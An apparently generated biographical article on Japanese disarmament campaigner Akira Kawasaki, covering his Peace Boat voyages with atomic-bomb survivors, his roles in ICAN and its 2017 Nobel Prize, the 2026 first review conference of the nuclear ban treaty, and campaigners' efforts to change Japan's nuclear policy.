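# Akira Kawasaki: His Work at Peace Boat and in the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons

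## How did Akira Kawasaki come to disarmament work and to Peace Boat?

Akira Kawasaki (川崎哲, born in Tokyo in 1968) is a Japanese campaigner for the abolition of nuclear weapons. He works for Peace Boat and sits on its executive committee. Peace Boat is a Tokyo-based non-governmental organisation that runs educational voyages and campaigns for peace and disarmament. Kawasaki also represents it on the international steering group of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of non-governmental organisations founded in 2007 that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017.

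He is also ICAN's president, the executive director of the Japan Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, and co-chair of a council that drafts proposals for Japanese peace policy, according to OutNow's *ピースボート共同代表の「川崎哲」氏がプロ向け執筆プラットフォーム「theLetter」でニュースレター配信を開始* (2026), a profile the company published when he started a newsletter on its platform in September 2026. He turned 58 on 24 November 2026, two days before he was due to leave for a treaty conference at the United Nations in New York.

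A few terms come up constantly in his work. Hibakusha are the survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and campaigners also use the word for people harmed by nuclear tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, limits nuclear weapons to five recognised states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and commits its parties to pursue disarmament. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or ban treaty, applies the same rules to every member. It forbids developing, possessing, using, threatening to use or deploying nuclear weapons, and helping anyone else to do so. Governments adopted it in July 2017 and it took effect in January 2021. By November 2026, according to Peace Boat's *禁止から廃絶へ* ("From prohibition to abolition"), 101 countries had signed or joined it, more than half the world's states. Japan has done neither, and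 its government relies on the nuclear umbrella, the United States' promise to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

### Hiroshima, Iran and the Gulf War

Most public information about Kawasaki's early life comes from Kawasaki himself, chiefly from columns he wrote in late 2009 for the Hiroshima Peace Media Center, part of the newspaper Chugoku Shimbun. The columns are best read as recollections, some of events more than twenty years earlier.

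Kawasaki's father was a university professor who was keenly involved in the antinuclear movement. Kawasaki (2009) recalled in *Peace Boat, a bridge to the world* that he heard about these activities as a child. In the early 1980s, as the movement grew worldwide around a United Nations session on disarmament, his father took him to Hiroshima, where he felt the passion of the thousands of people who had gathered over the issue. He was in his second year of junior high school, so 13 or 14.

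Kawasaki doesn't trace his career directly to that visit. He is sure that his father influenced him, but in high school he gave his time to water polo and school festivals and took part in no peace activities. After high school he spent a month in China, missing his university entrance ceremony, and then enrolled in the law faculty of the University of Tokyo.

The more important journey came in his second year there, when he was about 20. The Iran-Iraq war had just ended, in 1988, and he wanted to see Iran after it. On the plane, the man in the next seat invited him home, and he stayed with the family for a week, as Kawasaki (2009) recalled in *I still ask myself*. He later thought this reckless, since Iranian forces had killed a young Japanese traveller during the war. In a lecture at Takasaki City University of Economics, printed as Kawasaki's *僕の仕事は、世界を平和にすること。* (2023) ("My job is to make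 the world peaceful"), he added that his host had shown him the war damage and the cemeteries around Tehran while describing what he had lived through.

From Iran he went on to Azerbaijan, Armenia and Turkey. Azerbaijan and Armenia were still Soviet republics, in conflict over territory. In Armenia he found thousands of people demonstrating day and night for independence. He spoke neither Armenian nor Russian, so he looked for someone who spoke English. A middle-aged woman asked him, "What do you want to know?" He could not say. She looked after him for a few days anyway and explained the country's history and the conflict. At the end of the column, Kawasaki words her question differently, as "What do you want to do?", and says it has stayed with him.

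In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and a US-led coalition began assembling troops in the region. Kawasaki was by then studying Persian to keep in touch with the people he had met. In *Grasping the gap between ideals and reality*, he described how the class opened the textbook as usual and never mentioned the war about to start next door to Iran. He decided such study was pointless, stopped going to almost all his lectures, and started a group against the Gulf War with close friends. He joked that he belonged to the faculty of "outlaws", or to the department of printing, because he copied so many flyers. His degree took two years longer than it should have.

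Kawasaki gave a shorter account in his 2023 lecture. After he came home from Iran, a new war broke out, and he could not accept that people in the region he had travelled through had to go to war again. In both accounts, he opposed a particular war before he turned to nuclear weapons. His childhood visit to Hiroshima may have given him a feeling about the bomb, but he said in the lecture that he came to face the issue of nuclear weapons during his work with non-governmental organisations.

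### Seven years of paid care work

Shortly before graduation, a friend who was about to enter the Foreign Ministry took Kawasaki out for a drink. The friend said he was becoming a diplomat to protect Article 9, the clause of Japan's constitution that renounces war, and that anyone who wanted peace should work for it from inside the government. Kawasaki thought about it and decided he preferred the freedom to choose his own activities. He has spent much of his later career arguing with the ministry from outside.

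This freedom left him with little income. Members of his group each put in 300 yen at meetings to cover the rent of a small office, and Kawasaki kept the books for a few years. A dishonest photocopier lease left them 2 million yen in debt and in need of a lawyer. To support himself, he worked for about seven years as a home helper for disabled people. The government paid for the job, and its fixed hours let him fit the peace work around it. He also supported foreign labourers and homeless people. In the 2023 lecture he described caring for disabled people and supporting foreigners as the volunteering that filled his student days, while the 2009 column describes the care work as a paid job. The two accounts could both be true if the volunteering led to the job.

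Care work in these years showed Kawasaki a harsh reality behind the lofty ideals of social welfare, and he drew a lesson from it about his own trade. He objected to the common view that people in non-governmental organisations are dreamers who ought to spend some time in a company first. He thought they understood the distance between ideals and reality better than anyone, because they would get nowhere otherwise. He was defending his own profession, and the 2 million yen suggests that gaining this understanding cost him money.

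### Peace Depot and the move to Peace Boat

In 1998, when he was 29, Kawasaki joined the staff of Peace Depot, a non-profit organisation devoted to nuclear disarmament, as a researcher. The same year he began to take part in Abolition 2000, an international network of organisations working to eliminate nuclear weapons. He ran Peace Depot from 2000 to 2002. English sources translate the title of that post as bureau chief, director or secretary-general.

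In 2003 Kawasaki moved to Peace Boat. He does not say why in the three columns that cover his life from childhood to Peace Depot, so any motive is a guess. He had studied disarmament at Peace Depot, and at Peace Boat he could present the subject to several hundred passengers at a time and to the people they met in port.

Yoshioka Tatsuya founded Peace Boat in 1983. Its first voyages aimed to reconcile Japanese people with their Asian neighbours and to study Japan's responsibility for the war, according to *Yoshioka Tatsuya*, a profile by the international conflict-prevention network GPPAC. By 2009 Peace Boat was chartering a passenger ship for three trips around the world a year, each lasting about 100 days and carrying more than 500 participants. On board, passengers attend workshops and seminars by visiting specialists and activists, and in port they visit the places they have been studying.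 *The floating peace village*, a book chapter on Peace Boat, describes this combination as a peace university. The organisation also has consultative status at the United Nations, which its staff use to submit recommendations, give presentations and talk to ambassadors. Kawasaki wrote that Peace Boat covers many issues but that he personally emphasised nuclear ones.

Kawasaki's title at Peace Boat differs between English and Japanese. In English he is an "Executive Committee member", which is how Kawasaki (2017) signed his statement on the day ICAN won the Nobel Prize. In Japanese he is 共同代表, literally "joint representative", a title he uses on his own website, as in *theLetterで「川崎哲のニュースレター」を始めます* (2026). Some newspapers translate this as "co-chair", which can be confused with his role as co-chair of ICAN from 2012 to 2014. Both titles refer to the same position, and neither means that he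 heads Peace Boat. GPPAC lists Yoshioka as the organization's founder and board chair.

The Japanese title fits one side of his job, since he is often the person the public sees. In *バースデー・ドネーション* (2026), a birthday message to his newsletter's readers, Kawasaki wrote that his current work on abolition would not be possible without his colleague Matsumura Masumi. He said he usually stands at the front, while she and many other staff, volunteers and interns do the preparation, produce the content and handle the practical side. His account is a reason not to credit him with everything Peace Boat does, though an anniversary thank-you is bound to be generous.

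### The Hibakusha Project

Kawasaki is most closely associated with the "Global Voyage for a Nuclear-Free World: Peace Boat Hibakusha Project", which takes atomic-bomb survivors around the world to speak about their experiences. He has coordinated it since 2008, according to *KAWASAKI Akira*, a profile by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament (APLN), of which he is a member. On the 2008 voyage, 103 survivors from Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave testimony at several ports. If the ship carried about the number of passengers that Kawasaki gave as typical, roughly one in five passengers was a survivor.

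Much of the work happens before the ship arrives. Kawasaki often flies ahead to the port to agree topics with local partners, invite guests and prepare documents. He also books buses and restaurants and checks that there are enough toilets. He says that misunderstandings across languages and cultures are routine and that unexpected things often happen. When the ship docks, the survivors tell their stories to local audiences, and there are also meetings with officials. On one voyage with survivors, Kawasaki talked with the mayor of Dikili, Turkey.

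Miyake Nobuo, one of the survivors on Peace Boat's *8th Global Voyage for a Nuclear-Free World* (2015), was 16 and riding a streetcar towards the centre of Hiroshima when the bomb exploded 1.8 kilometres away. He jumped out at that instant. The people who stayed on board died or were injured. By the time of the voyage, Miyake had been giving testimony in Japan and abroad since the late 1980s.

Nine survivors and one child of a survivor took part in the spring 2010 voyage, far fewer than in 2008. One of the survivors was Takayoshi Kajiyama, 68, from a town just outside Hiroshima, who would have been a small child in 1945. The Chugoku Shimbun reported that he visited his parents' graves before leaving. He was to join the voyage on 16 April, seventeen days before governments opened a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the United Nations in New York. At these conferences, normally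 held every five years, the treaty's parties examine whether they are keeping their promises, including the promise to pursue disarmament. The newspaper was following survivors who would travel to the United States to press for the elimination of nuclear weapons while the delegates met, and those whom age or poor health kept at home.

Age has become the project's main constraint. Anyone who lived through the bombings was at least 81 by August 2026, and a hundred days at sea is demanding at that age. That summer Peace Boat ran a much shorter voyage around Japan and several neighbouring countries. Peace Boat's *Connecting Generations* (2026) reports that about 400 local people, many of them hibakusha (atomic-bomb survivors), came aboard for peace forums in eight ports between 26 July and 15 August. They could also see a travelling version of "A Message to Humanity", an exhibition first mounted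 by the Nobel Peace Center in Oslo to mark the 2024 Peace Prize for Nihon Hidankyo, the national confederation of Japanese survivors. During that period Kawasaki attended the memorial ceremonies in Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August for Peace Boat and ICAN, according to Peace Boat's *Citizens' Actions for Nuclear Abolition* (2026).

Peace Boat is also bringing in a wider range of speakers. In March 2027 it plans to hold a forum on its 125th voyage around the world, with young people and practitioners from Asian and Pacific communities that nuclear weapons have harmed. This fits Kawasaki's argument in his 2023 lecture that reasoning about the bomb should start from the people under the mushroom cloud. He includes in that group the islanders who lived and worked near French test sites in the South Pacific, and Aboriginal Australians exposed to both British tests and uranium mining.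 Governments, he argued, usually discuss the bomb as a matter between powers, such as America and Russia or China and North Korea.

The travelling is meant to serve both an educational and a political purpose. Peace Boat's presentation *ピースボートの地球一周の船旅* ("Peace Boat's voyages around the world") describes a teaching method in which participants first imagine the pain that weapons cause, then learn the history and politics, and then try out ways of promoting disarmament themselves. Testimony is part of the first step. Kawasaki has observed that many people abroad knew the history of Hiroshima and Nagasaki but had never had the chance to meet someone who was there.

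In an interview with the Hiroshima Peace Media Center, *Akira Kawasaki (Executive Committee Member, Peace Boat)* (2017), Kawasaki said that Peace Boat believed its voyages had helped lay the foundation for the ban treaty and had influenced the mention of survivors in the treaty's text. The preamble does mention survivors, but it is much harder to establish whether the voyages contributed to this, because survivors were also speaking to diplomats through their own organisations and many other groups were making the humanitarian case at the same time. It seems fair to treat the voyages as one contribution among many, of unknown size.

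### Article 9 and nuclear power

Two other campaigns from his Peace Boat years lie partly outside the nuclear weapons field. One is the Global Article 9 Campaign, which promotes the war-renouncing clause of Japan's constitution as valuable to other countries too. *Akira Kawasaki*, an author biography on the American news site Common Dreams, describes him as "an initiator" of the campaign, so it may have had others.

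The event Kawasaki has described in most detail is an international conference on Costa Rica's peace constitution, which Peace Boat held in July 2009 when the ship stopped in Central America. Costa Rica has disbanded its armed forces. Experts from several countries compared its constitution with Japan's and discussed how the two might have more influence elsewhere. Kawasaki returned to the subject of Japan's constitution in a statement of October 2017, written on a plane to Iceland, where survivors were to give testimony. He criticised Japan for refusing the ban treaty and for moving to amend Article 9 so that the country could take part in war.

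The second campaign followed the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at a nuclear power station in north-eastern Japan. Campaigners held two Global Conferences for a Nuclear Power Free World, in January and December 2012, and Kawasaki was conference director of both. A biographical note, *Akira Kawasaki*, credits him with "central roles" in organising them. Opposition to nuclear weapons doesn't always extend to nuclear power, and many governments that reject the weapons run reactors. Kawasaki seems to connect the two causes through the harm radiation does to people. In the 2023 lecture he brought up Fukushima while discussing nuclear weapons, just before he turned to the islanders and Aboriginal Australians harmed by nuclear tests.

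## What did he do in ICAN, and what was his part in its Nobel Peace Prize?

In 2009 and 2010, Kawasaki and Tilman Ruff, the Australian doctor who was ICAN's founding chair, represented non-governmental organisations as advisers to the heads of the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament, which Japan and Australia had set up. After that cooperation, Peace Boat joined ICAN and Kawasaki became ICAN's vice chair, according to *ICAN and Peace Boat*, an account Peace Boat (2017) published after the Nobel announcement. ICAN had begun in Australia about three years earlier.

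### How ICAN is built

ICAN's members are organisations rather than individuals. It had 468 members in 100 countries in late 2017 and 731 in 113 countries by the end of 2025. They range from medical associations to religious councils, and each can choose not to take part in any particular action.

A steering group of eight to twelve of these organisations governs the campaign, which has its headquarters in Geneva. Under the rules in *ICAN International Structure* (ICAN, 2025), the group decides strategy, budget and policy, and supervises an executive director, who runs the daily work with a paid staff. The group meets about every six weeks and tries to reach consensus. If that fails, it votes, with one vote per organisation regardless of size.

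The seat therefore belongs to Peace Boat, and Kawasaki fills it as its representative. The rules now limit an organisation to six consecutive years, but Peace Boat has been in the group since July 2014. The rules have no clause about existing members, so presumably the count started when ICAN introduced the limit.

ICAN is a small organisation for its reputation, with an income of about 2.2 million Swiss francs in its annual report for 2025, nearly all of it from grants. The donors included the governments of Austria, Malta and New Zealand, several foundations, and the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International.

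### His posts, and whether he is still president

From August 2012 to June 2014 Kawasaki was one of three co-chairs, with Ruff and Rebecca Johnson of the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. In July 2014 ICAN abolished its permanent individual chairs, and he has represented Peace Boat on the steering group ever since. The group elects an administrative chair each year to run its meetings.

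In 2021 he also became president of the association through which ICAN is registered in Switzerland, according to his profile at APLN, the Asia-Pacific disarmament network. The association is legally responsible for ICAN. Since the steering group sets policy and the executive director runs the campaign, the presidency probably involves legal duties more than directing campaigners. ICAN's 2025 description of its structure does not mention a president.

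The sources conflict on whether Kawasaki is still president. ICAN (2022) named him as both a steering group member and president in a February 2022 document for Japanese members of parliament. In September 2026, his own website listed only the steering group seat, while OutNow, the company that hosts his newsletter, called him president. The missing title is weak evidence that his presidency has ended, since Peace Boat (2023) also left it out of a listing for press events around the G7 summit in Hiroshima, two years after he became president. He is probably still president, but only a statement from ICAN or Kawasaki would settle the question.

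### From a stalled treaty to a ban

Campaigners wanted a new treaty because the Non-Proliferation Treaty had stopped producing disarmament. It sets no deadline for disarming. Its review conferences work by consensus, so a single government can block a result, and the conferences of 2005 and 2015 both ended without an agreed document. Four states with nuclear weapons (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) are outside the treaty.

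The 2010 conference did reach agreement, and its final document expressed deep concern about the humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. Several governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross built on that statement. If the subject was what the weapons do to people, states without them had as much right to speak as states with them.

Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted conferences in Oslo (March 2013), Nayarit (February 2014) and Vienna (December 2014). Doctors, scientists and relief agencies described what a nuclear explosion would do to a city, and concluded that no state or international body could cope with the casualties. Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons, but none banned nuclear weapons everywhere. In Vienna the Austrian government pledged to work to close what it saw as a gap in the law. In December 2016 the United Nations General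 Assembly voted to start negotiations.

Kawasaki was a co-chair of ICAN during the Oslo and Nayarit conferences, and by the Vienna conference he was on its steering group. In *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) and the role of civil society*, Kawasaki (2021) wrote that the Red Cross and like-minded governments such as Austria led the humanitarian movement, with support from non-governmental organisations and hibakusha. He thought civil society also played major roles, the first of which was to get the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons recognised.

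Peace Boat's most visible contribution was bringing survivors to places where officials could hear them. By 2017, more than 170 hibakusha had given testimony through its voyages, in 84 cities in 59 countries. Kawasaki told the Hiroshima Peace Media Center that ICAN's partners in those countries organised public sessions and arranged for survivors to talk to diplomats. Those talks could plausibly explain the influence he claims on the treaty's wording about survivors. Peace Boat also says it played a significant role in the negotiations to strengthen the treaty, but it does not name the provisions it affected.

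More than 135 countries took part in the negotiations in New York in March, June and July 2017, according to an ICAN text reposted in Sharing4Good's *Three things ICAN is looking forward to in 2026*. No nuclear-armed state joined them. On 7 July, 122 states voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained.

The treaty's preamble mentions hibakusha twice, first as victims whose suffering was unacceptable and later among the people who have worked to eliminate the weapons. Articles 6 and 7 cover helping people harmed by nuclear use or testing and cleaning up contaminated land. Under Article 4, a nuclear-armed state can either destroy its weapons before joining and then let inspectors verify this, or join with the weapons, take them off operational status at once and destroy them on a binding timetable. The treaty left later meetings to decide which international authority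 would handle verification.

### The Nobel Peace Prize

The Norwegian Nobel Committee announced the prize on 6 October 2017, three months after the vote. The committee honoured ICAN for making people aware of the human catastrophe that any nuclear attack would cause, and for its "ground-breaking efforts" towards a treaty banning the weapons.

Kawasaki wrote his *Statement on International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) Winning the Nobel Peace Prize* on the flight to Iceland, before he had seen the committee's reasons. He was "both surprised and extremely happy" (Kawasaki, 2017), and took the award as a tribute to every person and group that had worked for abolition, above all the hibakusha. He thought it also honoured people exposed to radiation from nuclear tests and workers in nuclear facilities, though the committee's citation does not mention the workers.

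Three days later he was back in Tokyo, where he congratulated 20 survivors in person. "It is an award for everyone who has worked to eradicate nuclear arms," he told them, according to The Japan Times. Peace Boat held press conferences in Tokyo and events with survivors in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Beatrice Fihn, ICAN's executive director at the time, and Setsuko Thurlow, a Hiroshima survivor living in Canada, accepted the prize for ICAN at the ceremony in Oslo that December. Kawasaki did not accept it with them. Melissa Parke (2024), who later succeeded Fihn, recalled Thurlow's speech in a lecture she gave in Hiroshima, *ICAN 新事務局長メリッサ・パーク氏来広記念講演*. Thurlow had asked the audience to feel the souls of those who died in Hiroshima and Nagasaki gathered above them like a great cloud.

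Taken literally, APLN's profile overstates his part in the prize. It describes him as co-chair from 2012 to 2014, "leading the campaign to be awarded the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize", and at least one other biography of him has the same sentence. He shared the chair with two other people, and they gave it up three years before governments negotiated the treaty for which the Nobel committee honoured ICAN. From 2014 he represented one of the ten organisations in the group that governed the campaign. In the Hiroshima interview, he attributed the prize to the teamwork of ICAN's members worldwide.

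The Nobel laureate is ICAN, and Kawasaki was one of its leaders as the treaty went from a proposal to a vote. He helped to govern ICAN throughout that period, and two of the three humanitarian conferences took place while he was co-chair. Perhaps a dozen people at a time held that kind of responsibility.

### After the prize

In December 2017, Kawasaki said ICAN would make every effort to bring the treaty into force the following year. It did not enter into force until January 2021, because it needed 50 ratifications and received the fiftieth only in October 2020.

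Membership has grown slowly since. Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* ("The first review conference of the ban treaty is to be held"), counted 75 full parties on 6 September 2026, including 70 states that had signed and ratified the treaty and five that had acceded without signing. Another 25 had signed but not ratified, so the treaty did not yet bind them as parties. At least 47 of the 122 states that voted for the text in 2017 had therefore still not become parties.

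ICAN has also been training younger campaigners. In his 2017 interview, Kawasaki called for a system to prepare young people from Hiroshima for international work. The Hiroshima-ICAN Academy, which ICAN runs with Hiroshima Prefecture, does something similar for people from around the world. About 300 people took part in its five online seminars in 2025, and 20 of them, from 17 countries, then spent five days in Hiroshima. They met survivors and visited the institute that studies the long-term effects of radiation on them. Kawasaki met former students in New York in November 2026 and wrote in the newsletter post *Peace, our choice* that what they had learned in Hiroshima was still useful in their work. Kawasaki (2026) is a sympathetic source, and a better test of the training would be how many of the students are still campaigning some years later.

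### The review conference of 2026

He met them at a forum that ICAN held on 29 November, the day before the treaty's first review conference opened at the United Nations. About 400 people from 40 countries came. The conference ran until 4 December under the South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo. ICAN's *TPNW First Review Conference* (2026) explained beforehand that its task was to examine how the treaty had worked in its first five years.

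António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, opened with a video message urging every country that had not ratified the treaty to do so, according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026). A speech by South Africa's foreign minister impressed Kawasaki most on the first day. South Africa built nuclear weapons under apartheid and dismantled them in the early 1990s as apartheid ended. The minister argued from that experience that disarmament is a matter of political will. The minister also tied disarmament closely to democracy, and Kawasaki agreed.

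Peace Boat had announced a delegation that included Kawasaki and two colleagues from Japan. It submitted a working paper on the disproportionate harm that nuclear weapons do to women, arguing that women survivors should have a meaningful part in designing assistance. Peace Boat said before the conference that it was also offering interpreting support to Nihon Hidankyo and planning a session on the Korean peninsula with South Korean campaigners. Kawasaki sent reports home through his newsletter. He wrote that the speakers on victim assistance on the third day included Aboriginal Australians, Korean survivors of the atomic bombings, people from French Polynesia and a youth organisation from Kazakhstan. They spoke after the government delegates, in a slot of a little over an hour for the whole subject.

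The conference adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). In the declaration, the states rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as Jiji Press (2026) reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*. Deterrence is the idea that nuclear weapons keep a country safe by discouraging attacks. The states also called on every country outside the treaty to join.

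The fullest account of the results comes from Shimbun Akahata, the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party. The party supports the treaty and sent its leader to New York. The newspaper reported that 101 states had signed or joined the treaty, that there were 46 observers, and that Japan had stayed away. In the declaration, the states also warned that building artificial intelligence into nuclear command and early-warning systems would raise the danger, and asked nuclear-armed states to keep effective human control over any decision to use the weapons.

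The hardest practical matter was money for victims. On the eve of the conference, Kawasaki said a planned international trust fund was the main issue in putting the treaty into practice, and a draft outline of the fund already existed. The states did not create the fund, but they set up a special committee to work out its structure and financing, and agreed on a separate mechanism to match affected countries with donors. They will meet again from 27 November to 1 December 2028, with Indonesia presiding.

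Two days after the conference closed, Kawasaki said it had taken a further step from prohibition towards abolition. He saw progress on membership, victim assistance, the verification of disarmament, and gender. His view of victim assistance seems generous, given how much weight he had put on the fund a week earlier, although the agreement on a committee did move the idea forward. He was less positive about developments outside the conference, and highlighted the declaration's warnings about talk that normalises the spread of nuclear weapons, growing reliance on them, the modernisation of arsenals, and plans to deploy new types.

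### Does a ban work if no nuclear-armed state joins it?

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the ban treaty, as AFP noted in *ICAN: Nuclear States Spent $100 Billion on Weapons in 2024* (2025), carried by Asharq Al-Awsat. The treaty therefore does not bind them. Most of its members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so joining required little of them and removed no warheads.

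Critics can find support in ICAN's own figures. The nine nuclear-armed states spent more than $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024, about 11% more than the year before. By ICAN's count, six of them enlarged their arsenals in 2025. All nine were modernising them, and the world still had more than 12,000 warheads.

Kawasaki's reply rests mainly on norms, the shared expectations about what states may decently do. The title of his report on the conference's opening day translates as "Nuclear weapons must not become something normal". The argument behind it is that a weapon most of the world has outlawed becomes harder to defend in public, even for a government that never signed. In 2017 he similarly argued that the Japanese government would feel more pressure as more people took an interest in the treaty. Campaigners often cite the 1997 ban on landmines, which helped to shrink the trade in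 them even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. That precedent has weakened lately. Parke noted in ICAN's 2025 annual report that European politicians were threatening to leave the landmine treaty.

ICAN adds a financial argument. With PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, it found that the number of financial institutions with significant investments in nuclear weapons producers had fallen by 23% since the treaty took effect. It also counted at least 133 institutions, managing $4.7 trillion, that had expressed support for the treaty. The fall in investors is the more useful figure, though the treaty may not have caused all of it, since investors have other reasons to sell. The $4.7 trillion is everything the supportive institutions manage, not money they withdrew from weapons companies, and a statement to the press was enough for an institution to be counted. Companies earned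 at least $42.5 billion from nuclear weapons contracts in 2024, and as long as governments keep paying them, having fewer investors is more inconvenient than threatening.

A more realistic test for the coming years may be whether countries under the American nuclear umbrella join the treaty, since they have no nuclear weapons of their own to dismantle. Kawasaki said in 2017 that at least one of them needed to sign and ratify it. Just before the review conference, he still listed how to bring them in as one of the open political questions. Australia, one of these countries, was sending the deputy speaker of its lower house as an observer.

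## How has he tried to change Japan's policy on nuclear weapons?

Japan relies on the same American nuclear umbrella as Australia, but its government did not send even an observer to the review conference. Kawasaki has tried to influence the government since at least 2009, as an adviser, petitioner, witness and critic. He wants Japan to join the ban treaty, and in the meantime to attend its meetings and keep nuclear weapons out of Japanese ports.

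### His posts in Japan

In an advisory role at the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament in 2009 and 2010, Kawasaki had access to its two co-chairs but did not sit on the commission. Campaigners were hopeful at the time because President Obama had just called for a world without nuclear weapons in a speech in Prague. Three weeks after that speech, Japan's foreign minister, Nakasone Hirofumi, said that disarmament had to take account of the real security environment, and that conditions in East Asia made American deterrence important, including nuclear deterrence. Seventeen years later, a ministry official told Kawasaki's colleagues much the same.

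Kawasaki co-chairs the Japan NGO Network for Nuclear Weapons Abolition, the main channel for requests to the ministry. APLN credits him with using the post to promote dialogue on nuclear policy between the government, members of parliament and civil society. ICAN had no Japanese branch in 2017, and Kawasaki told the Hiroshima Peace Media Center that the Network served as ICAN's platform in Japan.

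He also publicly represents the Japan Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which shares a website with the Network. OutNow's profile called him the Campaign's executive director. The Campaign's own notice of a press conference, *核兵器禁止条約第1回再検討会議に渡航するNGOによる共同会見* (2026), lists him as speaking for ICAN, the Campaign and Peace Boat but gives no title, so his exact title rests on OutNow's profile.

Kawasaki also works on defence policy more broadly through the Peace Plan council (平和構想提言会議), a group of academics and campaigners that he chairs jointly with Aoi Miho, a professor of constitutional law at Gakushuin University. It first met in 2022, with 15 members, to write an alternative to the security policy that Prime Minister Kishida's government was drafting. Its second phase began on 4 June 2026 with 19 members and a statement whose title translates as "Towards security without weapons: not giving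 up on pacifism". Of the ten members due to appear at a public meeting that September, six were current or retired professors and one was the head of Peace Depot, where Kawasaki began his career in disarmament.

According to an undated APLN profile, Kawasaki lectures at Keisen University and sits on the board of the Peace Studies Association of Japan. In 2021 the Hiroshima Peace Center gave him its 33rd Kiyoshi Tanimoto Peace Prize, which honours a Methodist minister who survived the Hiroshima bombing and spent much of his life helping other survivors.

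### Talking to ministries and parliament

In its dialogue with the government, the Network takes a request to the Foreign Ministry, where an official receives it and explains the government's position. The campaigners then publish the answer. They also brief members of parliament and sometimes appear as witnesses before parliamentary committees. None of this obliges the government to act, but it does get the government to state its reasons, which gives campaigners specific arguments to answer.

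In February 2024, according to his website, Kawasaki gave evidence to the upper house's research committee on foreign affairs and security. He spoke about a proposed treaty to end the production of fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. Such a treaty would limit how many new bombs a country could build, but would not necessarily affect its existing bombs or material. The Japanese government has long supported the idea, so campaigners and officials had some common ground on this issue.

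In February 2025 Kawasaki published a response to the Foreign Ministry's review of the ban treaty, calling the review extremely one-sided and inadequate. Taking part in the dialogue has evidently not made him reluctant to criticize the ministry in public.

### The request of October 2026

In the autumn of 2026, campaigners tried to persuade Japan to attend the ban treaty's first review conference. The Japan Campaign's website advertised a rally outside parliament on 8 October, *被爆者とともに声をあげよう* (2026) ("Let's raise our voices with the hibakusha"), to demand that Japan join the treaty. On 29 October the Network asked the Foreign Ministry for Japan to sign and ratify the treaty and attend the conference. The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made a similar request to Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae in person the next day. Kawasaki described the response on both occasions as very cautious and negative.

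The senior ministry official who met the Network said Japan shared the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. He called the treaty important because it could be the "exit", the last step toward that goal. But he cited the severe security environment around Japan as a reason for caution. He also said the ministry doubted that the treaty could produce real disarmament, because no nuclear-armed state had joined.

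Kawasaki answered on 2 November that the government had offered no convincing reason to stay away. He argued that the treaty strengthens the norm that nuclear weapons are unacceptable, and that this makes both the world and Japan safer. On this view, the dangers in Japan's region are a reason to support the treaty, since Japan has more to lose than most countries if the use of nuclear weapons becomes thinkable.

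This works only if norms restrain governments that already have nuclear weapons, and the ministry's second reason is that it doubts they do. Still, both of the ministry's reasons are stronger arguments against joining the treaty than against observing a meeting, because an observer does not take on the treaty's prohibitions. Australia sent an observer while remaining an American ally, although, unlike Japan, it is not close to North Korea.

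In a column for the November 2026 issue of Nihon Hidankyo's newspaper, Kawasaki argued that the Japanese government opposes the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons mainly because it fears the treaty would damage American nuclear deterrence. He wrote that the government's other explanations, such as its claim that the treaty deepens the division between states with and without nuclear weapons, conceal this reason.

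He based this on the treaty's first article, which also forbids members to encourage a banned activity or to let another country station nuclear weapons on their territory. A member therefore could not host American nuclear weapons or share control of them. Kawasaki thought receiving a ship with nuclear weapons aboard would probably count as assistance too. The government has also refused to make the three non-nuclear principles law, and he concluded that it does not want a legal ban on bringing nuclear weapons into the country.

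Other organisations were making the same demand. At a press conference in Tokyo on 12 November, Hamazumi Jiro, the secretary-general of Nihon Hidankyo, said citizens' groups had to work together to press the government to ratify the treaty, according to Shimbun Akahata. Yasui Masakazu of the Japan Council against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs said that Japan's participation was the most important thing still needed to strengthen the treaty's norm. Takami Mitsuaki, a retired Catholic archbishop of Nagasaki, planned to take a statue of Mary recovered from the rubble of the city's cathedral to America.

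The Japanese government did not attend the conference on the nuclear ban treaty, but Japanese campaigners did. Jiji Press's *A-Bomb Survivor Angry over Japan's Absence from N-Arms Ban Talks* (2026) quoted Setsuko Thurlow, who accepted the Nobel Prize for ICAN, as saying the day before the conference that the government "has a special responsibility" to tell the world what the survivors went through. On the eve of the conference, Kawasaki (2026) described the working papers that Japanese organisations had submitted in *核兵器禁止条約の会議でNGOが提案していること* ("What NGOs are proposing at the ban treaty conference").

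### The three non-nuclear principles

Meanwhile, the government was reconsidering a policy that campaigners had long taken for granted. In December 1967, Prime Minister Sato Eisaku announced that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or let others bring them in. Parliament has reaffirmed these principles several times since 1971. But they are not in the constitution or any statute, so a government can change them, as Kawasaki and Asano Hideo of the Japan Campaign warned in a May 2026 booklet.

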